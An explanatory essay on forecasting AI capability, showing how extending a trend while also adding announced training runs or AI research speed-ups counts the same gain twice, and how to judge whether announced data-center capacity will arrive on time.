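# Separating trend growth in AI capability from gains already committed by announced training runs

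## Capability trends, training runs and the two ways to forecast

Forecasts of AI capability usually draw on two kinds of evidence. The first is the scores of past models, which forecasters plot against release dates to find a trend line they can extend. The second is news about companies' chip orders, data centers under construction and planned training runs. A forecaster who extends the line and then adds the expected effect of the news may count the same gain twice, because the line already reflects gains from earlier projects of the same sort.

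A shop manager can make the same error. The shop's yearly sales have risen from $100,000 to $110,000, $120,000 and then $130,000, with an autumn promotion every year. Extending that trend gives $140,000 for next year. The manager has just booked the next autumn promotion, expects it to bring in $15,000, and so forecasts $155,000. But promotions contributed to every earlier total, so the $140,000 already includes an ordinary promotion, and adding $15,000 counts it twice. If the promotion were much bigger than usual, the extra sales would be a reason to forecast more than $140,000.

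In AI, the training run takes the place of the promotion, and it is a good deal harder to observe.

### From chip order to released model

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a training run sets them. Thousands of specialized chips process text, images and practice problems for weeks or months, while the training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's answers. Language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text. Most then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program rewards successful attempts.

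Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train one model. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI development, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3×10²³ FLOP in 2020 and its GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2×10²⁵, roughly 67 times as many. R&D compute also includes the operations a company uses for experiments, but not those it uses to serve users.

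A training run depends on a series of earlier commitments. A company orders chips or rents them from a cloud provider, and someone must build a data center to house them and supply it with electricity. The run can start once enough of the chips work together. The company then trains the model further, tests it for safety and, if all goes well, releases it. The lead time is the time from the decision to build compute or a model to its use.

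Growth rates differ along this chain. The last row of figures below comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study of training compute, and the other rows come from the summaries on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page as of November 2026.

| Link in the chain | Quantity and period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | about 2.5× |
| Data centers | Record computing capacity at a single site, since August 2024 | about 3.3× (a doubling every seven months) |
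| Company budgets | Compute spending at OpenAI and at Anthropic | 3× and 4× |
| Training runs | Training compute of the largest language models, mid-2020 to May 2024 | about 5× |

The rows cover different years and measure different quantities, so a forecaster cannot simply apply the rate in one row to another. Compute spending is broader than R&D compute because a company also pays for chips to serve its customers. A company's compute can also grow faster than the total supply of chips for a while if the company takes a larger share of that supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

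The 5× in the last row matters most here because it describes the growth in training compute during the years when many of the well-known capability trends emerged. Its 90% interval is wide, from 3.1× to 7.3×, and Epoch AI prefers a range of 4–5× a year for notable and frontier models in general. To check that range, its researchers projected forward from GPT-3 to the release date of GPT-4. Growth of 4× a year gave 1×10²⁵ FLOP and 5× gave 3×10²⁵, and their estimate for GPT-4 itself lies between the two. However, they already knew about GPT-4 when they chose the range. Using only data from before GPT-3, they would have had a range of 3–7×. They recommended 4–5× as a baseline for future growth, which forecasters would then adjust for any known bottlenecks or speed-ups.

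Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability, through better methods or data. If a result that took 10²⁵ FLOP last year takes a third of that now, algorithmic progress was 3× for the year. This figure is only an illustration, since researchers dispute the real rate. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained through algorithmic progress. If a company uses 5× as much training compute as in its previous run and its methods have become 3× as efficient, its effective compute has grown 15×, so the new run should do about as well as a run 15 times the size of the previous one would have done with the old methods.

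### Two yardsticks

To draw a trend, forecasters need a measure of capability that stays usable for years. Single benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) don't last that long, because models soon get nearly everything on them right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. Each model needs scores on at least four of them, out of a pool of more than three dozen, by Epoch AI's count. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. To give the scores some meaning, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, which shows how well a model with a given ECI should do on it.

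Since September 2024 the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI calculated this rate by fitting a straight line through the scores of 13 models, each of which had the top score when it came out, using data from 1 September 2026. The series starts with OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. The date of the change in pace is less certain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put it in April 2024, some months before any reasoning model was on sale, and found that growth was 90% faster after that date.

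Two newer readings, both from November 2026, are higher. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The 2.4-point gap with Epoch AI's figure is weak evidence of a faster pace, because OpenAI's figure covers a shorter period and uses a slightly different index.

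The other reading comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent part of the autumn examining internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on the benchmark index Anthropic uses has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released; an earlier estimate without the newest of them was 1.7. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on. For public models, 14 points a year remains the starting figure.

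METR also maintains the other common measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve on which the predicted chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

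An AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes tasks much sooner than a person would, so the horizon does not measure how long the AI works. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks and is not 50% on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Estimates of the horizon's doubling time range from about seven months to less than four. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) gave roughly 210 days for the long run, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives four months. Some readings of METR's data from early 2026 put growth as high as tenfold a year,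 or a doubling in a little over three and a half months. Over a year, the horizon grows 3.3-fold if it doubles every 210 days and 8-fold if it doubles every four months.

Reading doublings as equal steps has another problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Fast growth while models cross that band is therefore weak evidence of how fast they will improve beyond it.

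METR's task suite has reached the limit of what it can measure. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and lower estimates can also be very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The suite contains few very long tasks, and METR has only guessed how long many of them take humans. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities still grow exponentially on the new plot, but that models do worse on work that calls for judgment. Models also designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful.

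Horizons on test tasks are also much longer than those on everyday research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That is close to a 50% horizon of a few hours, at a time when METR's suite could no longer measure the best models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data of this kind to argue that the well-known extrapolations badly overstate what AI can do at work. OpenAI's figures are also imperfect, because staff may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve. Still, a forecast in ECI points or horizon hours is a forecast of test results, and using it to predict research output requires a separate argument.

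### Extending the line, or adding up the projects

A trend forecast extends a line or curve fitted to past capability, without considering particular projects. Epoch AI's ECI line, for example, uses only release dates and scores. The last model in the fit dates from June 2026, and the extended line reaches 170 points on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. To get the interval, the researchers refitted the line to 500 resampled sets of scores and allowed for the usual scatter of models around it.

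A trend forecaster does not need to know how much larger runs, better data and unpublished methods each contributed to past scores, because the scores already reflect all of them. But a trend forecast responds late when conditions change. In January 2026 Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and the long-run doubling rate implied somewhat less than 20 by year-end; she raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast much too conservative. The interval around the 12-hour estimate is wide, so the size of her error is hard to state, but it seems clear that the forecast was too low.

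A trend line through released models also misses the stronger models that companies hold back. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in 2026 and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He argues that this reading no longer held once METR added Anthropic's internal models.

A pipeline forecast estimates what particular projects (chips ordered, data centers under construction, planned runs, models awaiting release) will add to capability. Its strength is timing, because the forecaster can use information that a trend line through past scores leaves out, such as a much larger data center opening in the spring or a company postponing a run.

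The weak point in forecasting from known projects is estimating how much capability they will add. Greenblatt describes a case from 2025, when companies were about to greatly scale up reinforcement learning and get much larger training runs to work. He had found it reasonably compelling that progress would then be very fast, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by August. The projects did go ahead. He counts several serious runs much bigger than GPT-4's, including GPT-5's, though outsiders can only estimate GPT-5's training compute. Progress was somewhat faster than in earlier years, but there was no very large jump.

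Pipeline forecasts can also be too low. According to Infobae, METR was confident that the speed-up at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in compute, and very tentatively attributed around 80% of it to the use of AI in research. A forecaster who had tracked every chip and building would have missed this speed-up. The list of projects is also less complete for later years. Most of the projects that will matter beyond the lead time of a data center do not exist yet, so an empty list for 2030 is not evidence that progress will stop.

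The two methods also share evidence. To estimate how many ECI points a run with ten times the compute will add, a pipeline forecaster has to look at what larger runs added in the past, and the scores behind the trend are almost the only evidence of that. A large run due next year is on the pipeline forecaster's list, and if it produces a record-setting model, that model also becomes the next point on the trend forecaster's line.

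## How the same gain gets counted twice

Suppose a company announces in January that this year it will train a model with eight times the compute of last year's largest run. A forecaster who has been extending the ECI trend should probably not add much for it. As with the shop's autumn promotion, the trend already includes an ordinary year's run, and in AI an ordinary run is larger than the last by about the usual factor.

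A forecaster counts the same gain twice by taking a trend forecast and adding the effect of an input whose growth the trend already includes. An announced training run should change the forecast only by the effect of its surprise, which is the difference between the input growth now expected and the growth already in the trend. If the planned run is about as large as the trend implied, the surprise is zero. The forecaster has learned which company will do the run and roughly when, but had already assumed that someone would. The news can still narrow the range around the forecast, because a sudden slowdown is now less likely.

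### The surprise rule

For training compute and the ECI, the rule for one year ahead is:

**forecast gain = trend gain + k × (log₁₀ of expected compute growth − log₁₀ of embedded compute growth)**

Here k is the number of ECI points that a tenfold increase in compute adds if algorithms stay the same. The logarithm turns each multiplication by the same factor into an equal step, so tenfold growth counts as 1, hundredfold as 2, and fivefold as about 0.70. This suits the ECI, which has risen by a fairly steady number of points a year while compute has been multiplying. "Expected" growth already allows for the chance that the run is late.

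In the illustrative example below, the trend is 14 points a year and the compute growth embedded in it is 5× a year. Half the gain comes from larger training compute and the rest from better algorithms and data. Compute therefore contributed 7 points a year while growing 5×, which is 0.70 of a tenfold step on a log scale, so k is 7 ÷ 0.70, or about 10 points per tenfold increase in compute.

The planned run has 8× the compute, and log₁₀ of 8 is about 0.90. That is 0.20 more than the expected 0.70, which adds about 2 points and raises the forecast from 14 to 16. A forecaster who instead adds the run's whole effect (10 × 0.90, or 9 points) gets 23.

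The year's gain is 16 points, with 7 from algorithms and data and 9 from the larger run. The total of 23 counts compute growth twice, because it also includes the 7 points from an ordinary year's compute growth, and the planned run is that year's compute growth.

The size of the error does not depend on the size of the run. It is always k times the embedded growth, which is 7 points here:

| Compute growth now expected | Gain by the surprise rule | Trend plus the run's whole effect |
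|---|---|---|
| none | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| 3× | 11.8 | 18.8 |
| 5× | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| 8× | 16.0 | 23.0 |

The naive method is hardest to defend in the 3× row, where a company announces a run that falls short of the usual growth and the forecaster responds by raising the forecast from 14 points to almost 19.

It is easy to compare growth over mismatched periods. Embedded growth is a yearly rate, while companies tend to compare a new model with their previous one, however old that is. If the 8× run comes 18 months after its predecessor, it falls short of the roughly 11× that the trend implied over that time, and the forecast for the 18 months drops from 21 points to about 19.5.

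The definition of k assumes that algorithms stay the same, but they were improving while compute grew. Dividing the whole 14-point gain by 0.70 gives a k of 20, which is too high because it includes the gain from better algorithms. With that k, the 8× run seems to add 4 points instead of 2.

The embedded growth itself is uncertain. At the low end of Epoch AI's interval, 3.1× a year, k is about 14 if compute still accounts for half the gain, and the 8× run adds nearly 6 points. At the high end, 7.3×, the run adds 0.3 points. The 5× and the 14 points also come from different periods. The 2 points in the example are therefore much less certain than the arithmetic suggests, but all of these estimates are below the 9 points that the naive method adds.

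### AI help with AI research

Trends in AI capability depend on more than compute. AI models now write much of the code for the experiments that lead to their successors, and many forecasters expect this help to speed up progress. They must decide whether to add the expected speedup to the trend.

Users of LessWrong, a forum where AI forecasters often debate, argued about this when METR posted its first time-horizon results there in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* gave a doubling time of around seven months over the previous six years. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that growth would be faster than exponential. He suggested each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before.

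One commenter objected that adding a boost from AI assistance to the trend line counted the same gain twice. Engineers had been reporting significant and growing productivity gains for some time, so the commenter argued that the trend already included them. The reply was that AI had been speeding up research, but only by single-digit percentages, which nobody could distinguish from zero in the data, and that the effect would be large later if trends continued.

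The case for double counting relied on research engineers who reported speed-ups of more than 3×, but the user habryka, who programs most days, was sceptical and guessed 1.5×, or 2× in a good week. The 3× turned out to refer only to writing code, and waiting for experiments to finish had become the new bottleneck. One participant thought that coding three times as fast might speed up algorithmic progress by about 30%.

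The running example can test both positions. Suppose AI assistance speeds up only the 7 points a year that come from algorithms and data. If researchers worked 1.05× as fast with AI during the years behind the trend, they would have produced about 6.7 points a year without it. If the speed-up now becomes 2×, they produce 13.3. Adding the 7 points from compute gives a forecast of 20.3, which is 6.3 above the trend. A forecaster who overlooked the speed-up already in the trend and doubled the 7 would get 21. On these numbers, the double count is only 0.7 points, and almost all of the speed-up is new.

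Now suppose the past speed-up was 1.5×. The unassisted figure is then 4.7 points, a 2× speed-up raises it to 9.3, and the forecast is 16.3. Doubling the 7 would now overstate the gain by 4.7 points. If AI was already doubling the pace of research throughout the period, the 7 points already include the speed-up and nothing should be added.

So the argument was about one number, the average speed-up while the trend was forming. The low figure is easier to defend for METR's original series, because most of those six years came before coding assistants were very useful. It is harder to defend for a recent trend. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI tools had raised the value of their work by 1.4× to 2×. METR doubts that the effect is so large, and the value of someone's work is not the speed of research. Still, if even a modest part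 of the effect is real, some of it is already included in the 14 points a year since September 2024. A forecaster cannot apply the "single-digit percentages" from a 2025 discussion to that trend.

The objecting side also argued that programmers' productivity may have been growing exponentially for about two years, and that the curve would have been flatter without this growth. If research gets harder as a field advances, growing help from AI may be keeping the line straight. The trend would then already include the growth of that help as well as its average level, so further growth at the old pace would add nothing to the trend. One reply was that exponential growth proves little when the level is low, since a speed-up that goes from 1% to 2% to 4% would not be visible in a plot of time horizons. The simple sums above assume that research stays equally hard, so they probably overstate what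 a rising speed-up adds.

### One acceleration with two explanations

A forecaster can also count a piece of evidence twice. METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every three and a half months in 2024 and early 2025, compared with every seven months over the whole period. Growth had become about twice as fast, so the effects of the separate causes must multiply to about two. If AI assistance made progress 1.4 times as fast, all other causes together account for only another factor of about 1.4. Someone who attributes the whole acceleration to AI assistance, and then also cites it as proof that the curve bends upward for other reasons, is implying a fourfold acceleration when the observed one was about twofold.

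Peter Johnson, a critic of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, accused its forecasters of counting the same gain twice. *AI 2027* is a scenario of very rapid AI progress that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. The model predicts when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineers can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes that doubles in four and a half months. In about 40–45% of the simulations, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as in Kokotajlo's comment. In all the simulations, AI assistance also speeds up research, by a factor that rises from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 (Lifland's median) when the superhuman coder arrives.

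Johnson argued that a research speed-up like the one in the model would by itself explain the acceleration in METR's data, so the forecasters could not also use that acceleration to justify the upward bend. A computational physicist who writes as titotal suspected a similar overlap.

Lifland answered that the bend and AI assistance are separate mechanisms. The bend concerns how much extra effective compute the next doubling of the horizon requires, while AI assistance affects how quickly effective compute accumulates. He is right that both can operate at once, and a model may include both without double counting. But Johnson's complaint was about the evidence, and on that point the forecasters' later position is closer to his. In a reply to titotal at the end of 2025, they agreed that the recent acceleration was not strong evidence for a bend and said they relied more on conceptual arguments.

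There are two arguments for expecting the doublings in AI time horizons to speed up. First, an AI that outdoes humans on tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the doublings must speed up at some point. Second, very long tasks all depend on similar skills, such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes, so an AI that can handle a thousand-year task should need little more to handle a two-thousand-year one, whereas going from one minute to two takes a lot of new specialized knowledge.

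Neither argument uses METR's acceleration, so combining them with a research speed-up doesn't count the same gain twice. But they give little evidence of when the bend starts or how sharp it is, and the forecast depends heavily on both. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times add up to 4.5 ÷ 0.10, or 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite. With 5% the total is 90 months, and with 20% it is 22.5 months. Thomas Kwa, who worked on METR's paper, said it contains no superexponential forecast because nobody could choose between 10% and 20% without relying heavily on prior beliefs. METR (2026) later made much the same criticism of the forecasters' newer model, which is highly sensitive to the sharpness of the bend even though there is little data on it.

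It can be reasonable to treat an acceleration as evidence for a bend. In the discussion of *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, also on LessWrong, a commenter with a timelines model suggested that a shift from seven-month to four-month doublings might be weak evidence of superexponential growth, depending on one's prior. The commenter's model also included speed-ups from AI research. Including both is consistent as long as any acceleration attributed to the bend is subtracted from the estimated effect of AI assistance so far.

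#### Running the model backwards

If a model contains too much acceleration, running it backwards should give a rate of past progress that is too low. When titotal tried this with the *AI 2027* model, the research speed for 2022 came out at about 0.6 times the speed without AI, which would mean that AI tools had made researchers 40% slower. Nikola Jurkovic, one of the model's forecasters, had estimated that AI made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster in 2022–2024. The model's superexponential curve for time horizons also fitted the historical data poorly.

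Lifland and his colleagues traced the problem mostly to a bug. Their code raised the research speed from 1.1 to 8.5 in equal percentage steps, so the speed could drop below 1 when the code was run backwards. They had meant to apply the steps only to the part above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the intended speed is 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The error affected the forecast as well as the past, and correcting it made the median arrival of the superhuman coder nine months later.

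The bug has some bearing on Johnson's complaint. By titotal's estimate, AI assistance alone made progress about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022 in the faulty version, which would account for much of a twofold acceleration. In the corrected version, the past speed-up from AI assistance can be no more than about 10%, so a bend in the trend or some other cause could explain far more of the acceleration. METR had mentioned one such cause: companies had just begun training models specifically to act as agents, which may have given a one-time boost.

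After the correction, the superexponential curve fitted the old time horizons much better and the plain exponential fitted them worse. The forecasters attributed the good fit largely to luck, since they had not run the test before publishing, and they gave little weight to the oldest models in a short and noisy series. The corrections prompted by the two critics' work, along with a few of the forecasters' own, moved the median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

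Running a model backwards can expose surplus acceleration, as it did here, but even a good fit to the past cannot establish how much acceleration is right. In the same critique, titotal fitted two different superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. The curves were nearly indistinguishable over the measured years, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

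### When the inputs slow down

A forecaster who has learned to ignore unsurprising announcements may then make the opposite error and extend the trend even when its inputs are about to grow more slowly. David Rein of METR said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *47* (2026), that the exponential was a very good fit to the measured period, and added that there are "big questions" over how well it will continue.

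The surprise rule also covers slowdowns. If training compute grows only 2× a year instead of 5×, the surprise is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, and the yearly gain falls from 14 points to 10. After three years the unadjusted trend is 12 points too high, which is most of a year's progress at the trend rate. Even 10 points may be too high, because the example holds the gain from algorithmic progress fixed at 7 points. Researchers need compute to test new methods, so algorithmic progress may also slow if a company's total R&D compute grows more slowly.

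The *AI 2027* model allows for a slowdown by reducing compute growth and the contribution of human researchers after a set date, because neither investment nor the research workforce can keep growing at recent rates. Participants in the dispute expected the slowdown around 2029. A straight line through past scores doesn't include such a date, so the forecaster has to supply one.

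## How firm an announced run, data center or release is

The surprise rule uses the compute growth that a forecaster expects, and the running example has treated the 8× run as certain to happen on time. Announced projects are rarely that certain. Developers announce sites before anyone has cleared the ground, and AI companies sometimes stop runs that have already begun. A forecaster therefore has to assign a probability to an announced project before including it in the rule, and the best guide to that probability is how far the project has progressed.

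### A ladder of commitment

Projects pass through roughly six stages. The table starts with the firmest.

| Stage | What outsiders can see | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained but unreleased | Company statements, reports by outside evaluators, leaks | The company withholds the model or replaces it with a later one |
| Training run under way | Company statements, a suitable cluster in operation | A pause after a security incident, disappointing results |
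| Cluster operating | Satellite images of cooling equipment, permits | The owner rents it to another lab or uses it to serve customers |
| Site under construction | Satellite images, building permits, local filings | Late equipment, too few electricians, no power connection |
| Capacity contracted | Company filings, earnings calls | Refused permits, delays by the builder, a change of plan |
| Capacity only announced | Press releases | Lack of land, power, money or a customer |

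The stages that involve a building are the easiest to check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes a database of large AI sites compiled from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The chips at these sites need rows of chillers and cooling towers, which are hard to hide, and the researchers measure these to estimate how much power a site can use. They assume a site starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if there is still no sign of cooling or power equipment. The cooling estimates could be off by a factor of two because fan speeds are uncertain, though they were nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch AI knew the true capacity. Coverage is a bigger limitation, since the 13 American sites in the database at its launch held only about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide.

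Images cannot show what the chips are computing. For a run under way or a finished model, outsiders depend on the company and on any evaluators it lets in. The owner of a cluster may not be its only user, either. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns the Colossus 2 site in Memphis, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic and Cursor, which makes coding tools, as users alongside it. A forecaster who credits the whole site to SpaceXAI's next run, and also credits Anthropic with its share, has counted some of the chips twice. (Even a lab with a cluster to itself uses only part of it for any one run.)

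Photographs of a construction site can be more reliable than the builder's statements. A developer building a New Jersey data center for Nebius, a cloud company, promised 100 MW by the end of 2025. In September an executive said that the first 50 MW were almost ready. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, report that in mid-December only about 25 MW had power and workers were still installing chillers for the rest. They think the first 50 MW were finished in January or February, after ten or eleven months instead of the planned four. That was still very fast for the industry.

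A contract makes it more likely that data center capacity will be built, but is weaker evidence of when. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that Oracle delayed some of the data centers it is building for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of labor and material shortages. The total Oracle was to build did not change.

Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, another site for OpenAI, has had more serious trouble. In June 2026 Oracle told investors to expect the first delivery in the first half of 2027, but the site depended on a new gas pipeline. The state land office had already refused the pipeline a route across state land, and the federal energy regulator had opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate for first power to 2029. The Week's *Data centers* reports that Oracle has since issued a force majeure notice, normally meant for events outside a company's control,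 to protect itself if the project is late or fails. The permit filings available in May were a better basis for a forecast than Oracle's June earnings call.

Many projects never get as far as a contract. Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5 GW campus with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site, and the company's website has little beyond a contact button. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator had connection requests from large users for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand. Grid operators have their own rules for discounting such requests. Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis start to take a project seriously once it has at least two of three things: secured land, a definite power supply and approved permits. They also look for orders of equipment with long delivery times, since these require a deposit.

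Well-known backers don't guarantee that a project at this stage will be built. The partners in Stargate, the $500 billion program to build data centers for OpenAI, halted planned sites in the UK and Norway and decided not to expand the flagship site in Abilene, Texas, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026).

### Lead times grow with the size of the project

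An announced date can also be implausible simply because the project is too big to finish by then. Epoch AI estimated how lead times depend on the amount a lab invests in compute:

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | close to zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
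| Building a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Based on these figures, most of the very large sites that will open in 2028 should be under construction by the end of 2026, so a forecaster may be able to list them by then.

The table implies roughly one extra year of lead time for every tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI expects this to slow growth, because investors prefer to scale up in steps and see what each step earns before they pay for the next, and longer lead times delay that information. When Epoch AI did the calculation, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for lead times moves the date to around 2035.

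Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so one extra year per tenfold increase would delay the $1 trillion cluster by less than two years. Epoch AI gets a delay of about five years because it lets the delays accumulate as compute grows. Growth over the whole decade would then average about 1.5× a year instead of 2.2×.

Epoch AI is confident about the direction of this effect but much less sure of its size. It says the increase might plausibly be four months per tenfold step "instead of 8 months", which is also hard to reconcile with its headline figure of a year. xAI built the first Colossus cluster in 122 days, while projects of that scale typically take two years. Developers can start on permits before they have the money, and investors may find ways to judge returns without waiting for a finished product.

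The estimate also covers all of a lab's compute rather than a single run. Epoch AI thought that labs could keep increasing training compute by 5× a year for another one or two years by using a larger share of their chips for training. Its spending figures end in mid-2025, so labs would no longer be able to sustain that growth this way by 2026 or 2027. If Epoch AI is right, the surprise in the rule would then turn negative even if companies finished every site on time.

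### How much announced capacity arrives on time

The realization rate is the share of announced capacity or projects that developers deliver by the announced date. One of the few counts of past outcomes is Sightline Climate's, which covers 110 data center projects due in 2025. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that 26% of them were late and another 10% had quietly changed their target dates. If the two groups do not overlap, 64% kept to their original dates.

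In February, Sightline forecast that 30–50% of data center projects planned for 2026 would be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that developers had planned 140 projects totaling 16 GW for the year. About 5 GW were under construction, and up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) notes that Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations at that point. However, Sightline analyst Olivia Wang told Hiar that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead.

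In July the energy-data firm Currence also said that 30–50% of the year's capacity would be late. Its other figures, given in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026), match Sightline's from February almost exactly, including the 16, 5 and 11 GW, so Currence's estimate should not be treated as independent.

SynMax looks for milestones such as cleared land and foundations in satellite images, then checks them against permits, public statements and interviews. In spring 2026 it estimated that about 40% of American AI data centers due that year would miss their dates by more than three months. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) describes two of its examples, both sites for OpenAI in Texas. At the 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, due in the second half of 2026, workers had cleared land for six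 of the ten buildings by early April, and only one plot showed signs of development. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic.

The companies denied any delay. OpenAI said its construction program was on schedule and would speed up, Oracle said every site for OpenAI was on time, and SB Energy said the same of the Milam County site. These statements are hard to check because the Stargate partners do not publish their timelines. Neither do Amazon and Meta, according to Latitude Media.

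SemiAnalysis rejects the high delay figures. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that databases like Sightline's track large public announcements, many of them from inexperienced developers whose dates were never realistic. They say the two largest cloud companies had more capacity under construction than the 5 GW Sightline counted for the whole United States. In the six months to June 2026, their own forecast for the end of the year moved by about 1% for sites that the biggest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for space that others build and lease out.

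The objection to the sample is good, but the steadiness of the SemiAnalysis forecast is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a steady forecast can still be wrong and in June nobody could yet check this one against year-end results. SemiAnalysis also sells these forecasts. Its argument about unknown developers does not apply to Shackelford County, where the customer is OpenAI and construction had started. For a frontier training run, a forecaster would do better to look at the few sites that could host it than to apply either side's average.

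How soon a project is due also makes a large difference. Developers have announced 300 GW of American capacity for 2027–2030. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that 121 GW of it, or 40%, will be built. The forecast includes 49 of the 191 GW planned for 2029–30, about a quarter, and so, by subtraction, 72 of the 109 GW planned for 2027–28, or two thirds. Slow construction is expected to push nearly a third of that 72 GW past its planned year, so somewhat less than half of what developers announced for 2027–28 would arrive on time. These are forecasts too, but they show why applying one completion rate to every year would be misleading.

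#### What had arrived by November 2026

Sightline's and SynMax's forecasts cannot be scored until the year is over, but an older forecast by Epoch AI can already be checked in part. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW of total power during 2026 and gave a month for each. Its later figures cover only the power for the computing equipment, and a site's total is typically about 1.3 times that. The table below uses this ratio. The capacities come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), except those for Prometheus and Fayetteville, which come from a separate, undated Epoch AI ranking.

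| Site | Expected to pass 1 GW | Computing power supply, late 2026 | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | January | 1,037 MW | 1.35 GW |
| Colossus 2 | February | 946 MW | 1.23 GW |
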